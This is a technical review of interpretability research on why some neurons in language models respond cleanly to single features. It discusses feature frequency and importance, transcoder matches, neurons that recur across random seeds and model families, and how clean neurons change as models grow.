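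A frequent feature can make a neuron look dedicated to it when it isn't. Suppose French makes up 1 percent of tokens and shares a neuron with 100 phrases, each of which occurs on one token in 100,000. If the neuron responds equally strongly to French and to each phrase, 91 percent of its activations come from French. If another equally rare phrase replaced French, each feature would account for only about 1 percent. Both neurons respond to 101 features, but on most tests the first would look nearly monosemantic and the second highly polysemantic. Frequent features could therefore appear to have cleaner neurons even if they get no extra space in the model.

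### Learned features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski came closest to directly measuring how a feature's frequency relates to its alignment with a neuron. They studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the transcoder's output. The researchers called a feature a neuron feature if both directions closely matched those of the same neuron.

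Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were active on average more than ten times as often as other features. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, for example, they made up 9 percent of the features but 64 percent of the activations. In 11 of the 13 transcoders, they accounted for a larger share of activations in the second half of the model than in the first. This resembles the contrast in Pythia between phrases in early layers and contexts in middle ones.

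The result is weaker evidence that frequent features get their own neurons than it first appears, because it mostly compares neurons with other directions, not dedicated neurons with shared ones. Most neurons have a matching transcoder feature whether they are clean or not. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93 percent of neurons had output weights that closely matched the output direction of at least one feature in a transcoder with about 256,000 features.

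A typical neuron feature was also active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it may pick out one of several things the neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily units could be told apart by example texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on a wider range of activations.

The transcoder's own training may also contribute to the link. In one type of transcoder, many features that didn't match a neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, and rarely active features may receive too little training to move far. The researchers report that frequency doesn't fully explain this difference. When they set the features' starting input directions to those of neurons, the share that ended up at least moderately similar to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. The number of matches for the same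 language model therefore depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder.

When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer, while the transcoder had cleaner features for red that combined two to four neurons. Red is a common concept, so being common evidently doesn't guarantee a feature its own neuron in that layer.

### Importance within one task

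Circuit tracing measures importance more directly, by estimating how much each neuron contributes to a particular answer. Arora and colleagues applied it to the choice between singular and plural verbs in Llama 3.1 8B. When they left about 200 neurons unchanged and set the rest to their average activations, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing a single neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on more than half of 50 such questions. According to an automatically generated description, this neuron responds to "is" in text about state capitals.

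A neuron can be important for a task without being dedicated to it. One neuron that helped the model answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours, partly because earlier work found that a model reuses its arithmetic neurons in several tasks. Questions about state capitals are also a tiny part of ordinary text, so a neuron crucial for answering them may have little effect on the model's average loss.

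### Separating the causes

No controlled study appears to have varied the frequency or importance of features in a language model's training text and then measured which of them get dedicated neurons. Such a study would need to change one property at a time.

Researchers could do this by adding artificial contexts to the training text. Each context would be a passage that begins with an invented marker, which makes some later words easier to predict. They could then vary how many tokens these passages contain, how much the marker helps predict each token, and how often different contexts overlap.

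For example, one group of contexts could each cover 1 percent of tokens and lower the achievable loss on those tokens by 0.1 nats. A second group could each cover 0.1 percent and lower it by 1 nat. Representing a context from either group would reduce the average loss by 0.001 nats, so if the first group got more dedicated neurons, frequency would matter beyond its effect on average loss. Contexts in a third group could each cover 1 percent of tokens and lower the loss by 1 nat. Comparing this group with the first would show the effect of greater importance at the same frequency. Half the contexts in each group could regularly overlap with others, while the rest never did. The markers should be equally hard to detect, and researchers should assign them to groups at random and repeat the training from several seeds.

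The researchers would know where each context occurs, so they could measure how strongly every neuron responds to it and check whether the neuron also responds to other contexts or to ordinary text. They would have to test each feature on the same number of examples, so that neurons didn't seem more selective for frequent features just because those features supply most of their activations. They should also compare the best neuron with the best direction in the whole layer, to tell dedicated neurons from dedicated dimensions.

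## Neurons that recur across random seeds

When a model is retrained with a different random seed, a dedicated neuron should reappear if it is due to the training text or the task, but usually not if it is due to lucky initial weights.

Recurrence across seeds is evidence against chance only where dedicated neurons are rare, as they seem to be in language models. In Lecomte and colleagues' model with 256 features and 256 neurons, a given feature starts alone on its neuron 37 percent of the time. If runs are independent, only about 2 percent of the features that start alone in one run also do so in all of four others. With 4,096 neurons, the chance of starting alone rises to 94 percent, and about 78 percent of the features that start alone in one run also do so in the other four, even though luck alone decides which features share neurons.

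### Matching neurons between five copies of a model

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random seeds. They ran the same 100 million tokens through all five and correlated the activations of every neuron in the first copy with those of every neuron in the other four. For each neuron in the first copy, they kept only the best match in each of the others, whichever layer it came from.

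The best of 98,304 correlations will be above zero even for a neuron with no real counterpart. To correct for this, they also looked for the best match after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two, averaged over the other copies:

ϱᵢ = average over copies m of [max ρ(i, neurons of m) − max ρ(i, rotated neurons of m)]

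They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say that no threshold is principled.

### What the rotation controls for

Two training runs can learn the same information and store it in different directions. For example, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) took a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream of one Pythia-70M seed and applied it to the residual streams of other seeds. The average correlation of its feature activations between seeds was only 0.009 to 0.075, depending on the place in the model. When one stream was rotated to best match the other, the averages rose to between 0.25 and 0.44.

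Rotating an MLP layer's activations loses no information but moves its features off the axes. If two runs shared features but not neurons, the rotated coordinates would match about as well as the real neurons, so the excess correlation would be close to zero.

Suppose a layer's 4,096 neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, and one of them exactly matches a neuron in another run. The correlation is 1. After a random rotation, each coordinate has a correlation of around 0.016 with the same neuron, and the best of them reaches about 0.06, so the excess is 0.94. If the second run spreads the feature evenly over four neurons, the best match is 0.5 and the excess falls to 0.44, just below the threshold. If it spreads the feature over the whole layer, real neurons do no better than rotated ones. (Real neurons are correlated with each other, which changes these numbers.)

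Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two sparse autoencoders, with different seeds, on the output of the same MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B. Only 4.8 percent of the features recurred, and about three quarters of those matched the output weights of a single neuron. But they retrained only the autoencoder, not the language model, so a Gemma trained from another seed might have quite different neurons.

Whether neurons appear to converge across seeds can depend on the control. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) compared trained vision networks with untrained ones. Except at the narrowest widths, two untrained networks matched each other neuron by neuron better than two trained ones did, which the paper takes as evidence against convergence. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) instead gradually rotated the representations of convolutional networks and found that the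 networks' axes matched at above-chance levels.

These results may be compatible, because the rotation tests whether neurons match better than other directions in the same trained network, while the untrained baseline tests whether training improves the match. In transformers, the two tests agree. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* counts two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron, and finds very few matches between untrained networks.

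### How many neurons recur

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons, or 1.27 percent of the total, count as recurring because their excess correlation is above 0.5. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, at 1.26 percent, but much higher in GPT2-small, at 4.16 percent. Those two models have 36,864 neurons each, so about 460 recur in Pythia-160M and about 1,530 in GPT2-small. GPT2-small therefore has more recurring neurons than GPT2-medium, which has nearly three times as many neurons in total.

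Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of recurring neurons, but leave the question open. The subtraction could also affect comparisons between model sizes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, for another similarity measure, correcting a maximum for chance can reverse a trend with model size, because the chance level grows with the effective dimension of the representations. Neither idea explains why Pythia-160M, which is as small as GPT2-small, has nearly the same distribution of scores as GPT2-medium.

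The matches are fairly consistent across copies. For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues compared the correlation with its match in the best-matching copy to that in the worst. For recurring neurons, the two correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. If luck determined which features got neurons, a feature with a close match in one copy would often have none in another. The definition of a recurring neuron exaggerates this consistency, though, since a neuron with two excellent matches and two poor ones would usually miss the threshold.

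### Would a mixed neuron recur too?

A neuron can pass this test even if it responds to several features. Suppose its activation is the sum of one feature that both runs share and a mixture of others that differs between runs. If the shared feature supplies the same fraction of the variance in both runs, the correlation equals that fraction. A neuron that gets 10 percent of its variance from other features would still have a correlation of 0.9.

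*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* builds a theory of recurrence on this ratio, which it calls an isolation score. The network divides a limited amount of isolation among its features so as to maximise

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

N is the number of neurons, κ is a constant, and wᵣ is the importance of the feature ranked r, which falls in proportion to r^(−β). The best division gives each feature a score of (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Substituting this score into the correlation formula gives 1 − (r/r₀)^β. With β = 2 and a cutoff of 1,000, the 100th feature would have a correlation of 0.99 between runs, the 500th 0.75 and the 900th 0.19.

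The importance explanation assumes that importance determines which features a network isolates, and that different runs mix the remaining features differently. These assumptions could explain why a small set of neurons recurs across random seeds, but this argument doesn't test whether they are true.

The second assumption may be wrong. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under some conditions every neuron must recur, whether or not it mixes features. Their result applies to two ReLU networks if, at each of two consecutive layers, an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) turns the neuron inputs of one network into those of the other. If every neuron in the earlier layer also receives both positive and negative inputs across the data, and the next layer uses every neuron's output, then each neuron in the earlier layer must match one in the other network,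 apart from scale.

The proof uses the bends that ReLU neurons create. An affine map can't remove a bend, so the bends of the two networks must coincide. Yamins and Nayebi prove a similar result for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. If the task needs only some of the neurons, the theorem guarantees at least as many matches as the task needs neurons.

This theorem connects the gate explanation to recurrence without mentioning features. A polysemantic neuron would recur as reliably as a clean one if it were necessary in both networks. But in GPT2-medium, only about one neuron in 78 passes the threshold, so the theorem's conditions can't hold even roughly for most of the network. The runs may not agree closely enough, or they may solve parts of the task differently. GPT2 also uses GELU, which the main theorem doesn't cover. Determining whether recurring neurons are clean therefore requires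 evidence about the neurons themselves.

### What recurring neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues found that recurring neurons typically have larger weights and more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. The recurring neurons are also active on fewer tokens, and their inputs have high skew and kurtosis.

The large weights are the best sign of importance, because a neuron that keeps them despite weight decay probably does something useful. But they indicate how useful the neuron is now that it exists, not how useful the feature was before the network gave it a neuron. A neuron with a strongly negative bias also needs large input weights to be active at all. And in GPT2-medium, most of the neurons with the very largest weights respond to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of each text.

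The negative biases fit both the gate explanation and one version of the training history explanation. Jermyn and colleagues found the same negative biases in clean neurons whose number depended on the learning rate. Training settings could therefore affect how many clean neurons form in every run, even if luck doesn't determine which features get them.

The low activation frequency is consistent with the idea that common features get their own neurons, because a neuron that responds only to one common feature can easily be among the least active in its layer. Suppose 4 percent of tokens follow a comma, and one neuron responds only to those. Another neuron responds to 100 features, each present independently on 0.5 percent of tokens. The second neuron is active on 39 percent of tokens, about ten times as many as the comma neuron, although each of its features is only one-eighth as common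 as the comma feature.

The high skew and kurtosis help to identify neurons that may be clean, but they don't explain why those neurons are clean. A binary neuron that is on for a fraction p of tokens has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. This is 23 for the comma neuron and 1.2 for the mixed one, so low frequency is enough to produce high kurtosis.

Almost all neurons that activate very often have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when active they subtract something close to what they detected. Most are in the first quarter of the model, and they tend not to recur across seeds. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't understand.

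The output role explanation gets some support from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, which finds that neurons that match between model families have higher vocabulary kurtosis than the rest.

The correlation score gives more weight to common features. Suppose the comma neuron responds as strongly to ten rare features as it does to commas, each rare feature is present on one token in 10,000, and the rare features differ between runs. The correlation between runs is still 0.97, because commas account for nearly all of the variance. So a neuron that responds to 11 features can still recur almost perfectly by this measure.

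### Which features recur

After inspecting many recurring neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests and sorted the neurons into families.

Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single token, such as one word or part of a word, and appear mainly in the first two layers. Alphabet neurons, a special case, respond most strongly to a token that is just one letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. Eighteen of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron. Previous-token neurons, like the comma neuron, mostly appear in slightly later layers. Position neurons, concentrated in the first three layers, respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is.

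Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur throughout the network. Topic neurons respond to subjects or kinds of text, including medical abstracts, non-English text and places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Topic neurons are harder to label automatically, so the tests probably miss many of them. The output neurons in the late layers are the prediction, suppression and partition neurons.

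The table gives a rough judgement of how well each explanation accounts for each family. "Good" means the explanation gives a direct reason to expect such neurons, "weak" means it needs an extra assumption, and "poor" means it gives no reason.

| Family | Importance | Gate | Output role | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Good for common tokens | Weak | Poor | Poor |
| Alphabet | Weak | Weak | Poor | Poor |
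| Previous token | Good for common tokens | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Position | Good | Weak | Poor | Poor |
| Syntax | Good | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Topic | Good | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Late output | Weak | Good | Good | Poor |

Training history is a poor explanation in every row because all these neurons passed the same test against chance. Importance fits well partly because nobody measured how much any of these features lowers the loss, and it is easy to think of a reason why position or syntax should matter. Alphabet neurons are harder to explain by importance, since single-letter tokens are a small part of ordinary text. It would help to know whether the eight letters without a recurring neuron are the rarest.

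Single-token and position neurons are the main problem for the gate explanation. The embedding already identifies the token, and GPT2 also has a learned vector for each position. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this vector could directly contain whatever the position neurons add.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" suggests that the model uses single-token neurons to build an "extended" embedding with more capacity than the original. The same word can have up to four tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes first, and some of these neurons treat the versions alike while others distinguish between them. Another reason may be that GPT2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. A neuron can add information that is useful for reading a token without changing that token's score as a prediction.

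The gate could help explain why some neurons respond to a single token. GPT2-medium has to fit 50,257 token vectors into 1,024 dimensions. If their directions were random, a typical overlap between two tokens would be about 0.03, and the largest overlap with any given token about 0.13. A linear readout of one token would therefore also respond slightly to nearly every other token, while a neuron with a threshold of 0.2 would respond only to its own. Real embeddings of similar words overlap much more, but the principle is the same. This doesn't explain why the model uses a few neurons for particular tokens instead of extending the embedding some other way.

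The argument is weaker for position. A neuron could separate position from token information, but there are far fewer positions than tokens, and the model could make the position vectors as distinct as necessary.

### Several neurons for one feature

Many recurring neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Several neurons may respond to the same token, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 for the beginning-of-sequence token. This seems wasteful if neurons are scarce, because one neuron with larger output weights could have the same effect as two.

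There are five possible explanations for near-copies of a neuron within one model. Weight decay may favour spreading a computation over several neurons. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with output weights half as large, halves the penalty on the output weights but doubles the penalty on the input weights, so it lowers the total only if the squared length of the output weights is more than twice that of the input weights. Dropout could also favour copies, but GPT2 applies it to the output of the whole MLP layer, so it never removes a single neuron during training. Some copies may be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. Others may only look alike because they respond to the same common feature, while each also responds to different rare ones. The copies may also form an ensemble, as the neurons for year tokens may do.

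Literal copies are rare, which favours the last two explanations. Recurring neurons had more similar weights than other neurons, so duplication may be mostly limited to them. GPT2-small, which has the highest share of recurring neurons, also has the most similar weights.

Some neurons that appear to be copies of each other represent narrower features. For instance, several neurons respond to the token "an", but some of them distinguish between the word itself, the start of "anagram" and the middle of "gigantism".

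The remaining two possibilities have different consequences for the importance explanation. If each copy also represents different rare features, neurons are still scarce, but the recurring neurons aren't dedicated. If the copies form an ensemble, a common feature can be worth several neurons. The budget argument of Scherlis and colleagues doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a feature gains nothing more once it has a whole dimension. When neurons are noisy, however, extra copies can keep improving the reading of the feature. The text on which near-duplicates disagree could help distinguish the two possibilities. Disagreements should cluster around recognisable features if the copies also represent different rare features, and look scattered if they form an ensemble.

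The 105 beginning-of-sequence neurons may be a special case. Attention heads often attend only to this token when their output isn't needed. In the median head of GPT2-medium, the vector copied from this token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that switch a head off by making it attend there. The token therefore has a role in the model that no ordinary word has. The correlations also excluded activations on this token, so these neurons can count as recurring only because of how they behave on other tokens.

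Because some of the 1,253 recurring neurons in GPT2-medium are duplicates, they represent fewer than 1,253 different features, unless each copy represents a narrower feature of its own.

### When recurring neurons form

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on five copies of GPT2-small at three points during training. With the same threshold of 0.5, 4.74 percent of neurons recurred after a quarter of training, 5.56 percent after half and 5.71 percent after three quarters. So most of the recurring neurons were already present at the first checkpoint, but the study doesn't show how much earlier they formed.

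These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16 percent in the original experiment, which averaged over four matches and used 100 million tokens. Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately and used 5 million tokens. The choice of threshold affects the result even more. At the last checkpoint, 11.33 percent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.41 percent passed 0.6.

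More than 80 percent of the recurring neurons at one checkpoint still recurred at the next. The share was above 90 percent in the last two of the 12 layers, while the layers before the middle changed more. This stability would be expected if the features remain useful throughout training, but also if neurons are hard to change once they have formed, so the recurring neurons could still be leftovers from earlier in training.

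The axes of the residual stream seem to follow a different schedule. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Pythia models from different seeds at 29 points in training. The models came from *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of training runs with ten seeds for each of five model sizes. At the start of training, the real axes matched about as well as randomly rotated ones. The advantage of the real axes then grew to about 0.014 in correlation, with the largest increase after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

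The effect is tiny. Between fully trained models of different kinds, the average correlation was 0.27 for the real residual-stream axes and 0.25 after rotation, although it was higher for the real axes in every pair. The gate explanation gives no direct reason for these axes to match, because the residual stream has no gate acting on each coordinate. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser may let residual coordinates inherit the behaviour of MLP neurons that already match. The late increase is consistent with this, but the two studies used different models and different scores.

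Nandan and colleagues also tested how much recurring neurons matter by setting groups of neurons to zero. Zeroing all the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that the other neurons, about 94 percent of the total, together contribute almost nothing. This result is surprising enough to need replication before it counts as evidence for the importance explanation.

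Zeroing recurring neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer. Single-token neurons are common there, so the result fits the idea that these neurons extend the embedding. But errors in the first layer can also spread through every later layer, which could explain the greater damage.

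## What happens to clean neurons as models grow

If features share neurons only because neurons are scarce, larger models should have a larger share of clean neurons. Jermyn and colleagues found that the number of clean neurons rose with width in toy models with a fixed list of 512 features. But a larger language model may also represent more features, and then the prediction depends on how the model divides the extra neurons among its features. Under the budget rule of Scherlis and colleagues, the share of dedicated dimensions can stay constant. In the earlier example of a million features with importance falling as 1/rank², doubling the layer's 4,096 dimensions also doubles the number of dedicated dimensions.

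The most extensive measurements so far suggest that the share shrinks instead.

### Matching neurons between model families

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, counts the neurons that recur between models of similar size from different families. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For each pair of models, the researchers ran the same set of about 10 million tokens through both and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons that are each other's best match "Rosetta neurons".

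The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth of what it was. The exponents were in the same range for vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. For these, the researchers matched neurons in image generators with neurons in models that learn to represent images. The power laws fit very closely, but each was fitted to only three to six model sizes, so other curves might fit about as well.

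The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce many matches by chance. If all the correlations between two models with N neurons each were independent random numbers, about N/2 pairs would be mutual best matches. But two controls produced few matches, and neither showed a trend with model size. The first compared untrained networks. The second compared two trained models after shuffling the text positions for one of them, which kept each neuron's activation values but broke their connection to the text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained after the shuffle.

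The number of clean neurons doesn't always grow with model size. The image model DINOv3 showed no clear trend, unlike its predecessor DINOv2. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because DINOv3's training pushes intermediate representations to match statistics from earlier in training. By Gurnee and colleagues' stricter criterion, GPT2-medium has fewer recurring neurons than GPT2-small, even in absolute terms.

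### Dividing a budget of isolation

Dravid and colleagues use the allocation model discussed in connection with recurrence to explain the slow growth. Each feature has an isolation score s, measured in the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly. The score is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. If all signals are Gaussian, reading the feature from this neuron reduces the uncertainty about it by ½ log(1 + s). Raising the score from 0 to 1 therefore gains 0.35 nats, while raising it from 100 to 101 gains only 0.005.

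The network has N neurons, and the model assumes that their total variance grows at most in proportion to N. Together with the fixed noise, this limits the sum of the scores to κN, where κ is a constant. The network divides this budget so as to maximise the total gain, weighted by importance. As with capacity, all features that get a share must have the same marginal value, here wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ), where the importance wᵣ falls with rank as r^(−β). If the score reaches zero at rank r₀, this common value is the importance of the feature at r₀, which gives the scores quoted earlier:

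sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

For β = 2, integrating the scores from rank 1 to r₀ gives (r₀ − 1)², which equals the budget when r₀ = 1 + √(κN). Suppose a feature is clean enough to detect when its score is at least 3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between two models. Every feature up to rank r₀/2 meets this threshold.

| | Budget κN = 10,000 | Budget κN = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r₀ | 101 | 201 |
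| Features with a score of at least 3 | About 50 | About 100 |
| Their mean score | About 200 | About 400 |
| Their median score | About 15 | About 15 |

Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore only doubles the number of clean ones. In general, the number of clean neurons grows as N^(1/β), so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β from 2 down to about 1.4.

### Which assumptions produce the slow growth

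Nobody measured β independently. Dravid and colleagues assume it is above 1, which keeps the total importance finite. Any such value makes the count grow more slowly than the network. With β below 1, the same formula would make the count grow roughly in proportion to N. The observed exponents can't confirm the allocation model, because any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β.

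The researchers also simulated pairs of artificial networks and recovered the predicted exponents for six values of β. But they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial neurons. The simulation therefore shows that mutual matching can find neurons with high scores, but not whether training divides isolation as predicted.

The slow growth also depends on letting a single neuron become cleaner without limit. If we sum over whole ranks instead of integrating, the two counts in the example fall to about 39 and 78, and the most important feature takes about 60 percent of the budget. If no score can exceed 15, the smaller budget gives about 830 detectable features and the larger one about 3,300, so four times as many neurons give four times as many clean ones. The rule of Scherlis and colleagues has a similar limit, since no feature can use more than one dimension, which is why it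 can give a constant share. So scarce capacity and a power law of importance aren't enough to make the share of clean neurons shrink.

The allocation model also assumes that alignment with single neurons matters. A feature's score depends only on its best neuron, so spreading the feature over several neurons lowers the score even if the next layer can recover the feature perfectly. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, if the features vary equally, each neuron gets half its variance from each feature, so both scores are below 1 although the rotation loses no information. The model therefore needs something like the gate explanation to justify its assumption.

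### Matched neurons become more selective

Under the allocation model, matched neurons should become cleaner on average as networks grow, while the rest remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect and find signs of it in language and vision models. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, average vocabulary kurtosis (measured as excess kurtosis) rose with model size for matched neurons but stayed near zero for the others.

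For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where in each image it was active, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed rose among matched neurons and fell among the others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 predicted with 79 percent accuracy which of ten new images would activate a neuron. The images it had to pick out were again among those that activated the neuron most, so neither test shows whether the weaker activations were clean.

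Matching is more likely to select clean neurons. According to the allocation model, the correlation between two matched neurons rises with their isolation scores, so a gap between matched and unmatched neurons is expected at any one model size. The gap's growth with model size is more informative, but this selection effect may contribute to that too.

In the table above, the mean score of the detectable features doubles, but the median stays at about 15. Each feature that was already detectable becomes cleaner as the network grows, while new features that barely pass the threshold join the group. These two changes cancel out, so the share of detectable features above any fixed level of cleanness stays the same. The rise in average kurtosis is compatible with this, but the vision result is harder to reconcile with it, because there the share of matched neurons that passed a fixed test went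 up.

One possible reason is that the matching rule becomes stricter in larger models, where a neuron has to be the best match among more candidates. Researchers could test this by drawing the same number of candidate neurons from every model, or by requiring the same minimum correlation at every size.

Part of the increase in kurtosis could also come from the greater width of larger models, without any change in what the neurons do. Suppose a neuron's output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with 250 of 50,000 token directions, and the other token directions are random. In Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the neuron's excess kurtosis would be about 3. In Pythia-12B, which has 5,120 dimensions, it would be about 50, because random directions have cosine similarities closer to zero in a wider space. A neuron that favours no group of tokens would have excess kurtosis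 near zero in both models. Real token directions aren't random, so these figures are only illustrative.

The polarization result could still test the allocation model more strictly. If the count of matched neurons grows as N^(1/β), their mean isolation should grow as N^(1 − 1/β), so the two exponents should add to 1. With a count exponent of 0.6, for example, mean isolation should rise almost fivefold when the number of neurons rises 50-fold. Kurtosis and image judgements don't measure isolation on this scale, so the published results can't test this prediction.

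### More neurons for code and mathematics

If larger models have neurons for features further down the order of importance, their matched neurons should respond to more specialised text. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 contexts that activated each matched neuron most and sorted them by type of document. They divided each type's share of these contexts by its share of all tokens. In both Pythia and Qwen2.5, this ratio rose for code and mathematics as models grew. In Pythia, it fell for general prose and conversation. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift.

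All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger models didn't see more code than the smaller ones. This only loosely supports the importance explanation. Code isn't rare, since it makes up 12 percent of the tokens in the test, nearly four times as much as mathematics, and the researchers didn't measure how useful any of the features were.

Researchers looked more closely at a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. They ranked functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until their total token count equaled that of the JavaScript part of the collection. This selection identified the JavaScript functions with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations also came from JavaScript, scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random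 selection. That neuron often responded to PHP, another language used for websites.

The researchers then trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript (lower is better). Training on the matched neuron's selection gave a perplexity of 3.02, almost the same as the 3.01 from using the correct labels. The unmatched neuron's selection gave 3.23 and the random one 3.59.

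This is strong evidence that a single neuron can separate JavaScript from five other programming languages. But averaging over a whole function hides brief responses to other features, and a collection of code can't reveal responses to ordinary prose. The comparison also involves only one neuron of each kind at one model size, so we can conclude little from it about matched neurons in general or the effect of scale.

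### Fewer neurons with good descriptions

Earlier work found less encouraging results for larger models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL from its strongest activations and then predict its activations from the description. OpenAI's summary of the study reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 percent) scored at least 0.8, and that the method works poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, also describe a steep fall in scores as the explained model grows.

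The average score can fall while the number of clean neurons rises, so falling averages are consistent with the results on matched neurons. Suppose 10 percent of neurons are clean and score 0.8, while the rest score 0.1. If the number of clean neurons grows tenfold and the total grows 50-fold, the clean share falls to 2 percent and the average score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

Low scores could also mean that neurons in larger models represent things GPT-4 can't describe, but an experiment by Bills and colleagues suggests this isn't the whole explanation. They searched one layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. Atkinson and Feucht report that these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search was designed to find high scores, but it showed that the layer contained patterns GPT-4 could describe, though usually not on single neurons.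 High scores aren't reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons and found that even the most confident ones were far from faithful.

Human judgements of interpretability change less with model size. In the SoLU experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the ordinary model with 64 layers had almost the same share of interpretable neurons as the smaller ones, though with only 60 neurons sampled per model, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate decline. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used human participants to compare the interpretability of nine vision models and found no effect of model size or dataset size. Both studies measured the average unit, so a small group of neurons could have become cleaner without changing the result.

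### Does a larger model need its clean neurons less?

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Part of its evidence is that removing a neuron for French raises the loss more in a small model than in a large one.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, removing a French neuron had an effect 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. A simpler explanation may be that the neuron in the larger model is just as clean but contributes less to the model's processing of French.

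Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, studied 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how many standard deviations a neuron's activation was from its average, then squared that number to get a score. For each neuron, they found the labelled feature with the highest average score. These highest scores fell as the models grew.

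However, the test can only detect features on its list. In one dataset, the features are nine languages. If the languages were equally common, a neuron active only on one of them would score 8 for that language. If they also used commas equally often, a perfect comma neuron would score about 1 for each language, the same as a neuron unrelated to language. The decline could therefore mean that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons to identify languages and a larger share for features that weren't on the list.

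### Features that gain neurons and features that split

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* followed individual features across model sizes and found no single pattern. Single neurons became better at detecting programming languages and some facts about people as models grew. For parts of speech and two-word phrases, the number of neurons a probe needed hardly changed. Some simple features of the text, such as capitalisation, seemed to need fewer neurons in the smallest models.

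The researchers suggest two processes. In the first, models learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss, so a feature may get its own neuron only once the model is large enough. This resembles the moving cutoff in the allocation model. It may partly explain why programming languages gained neurons, although a probe might also find a better neuron by chance in a larger model because there are more to choose from.

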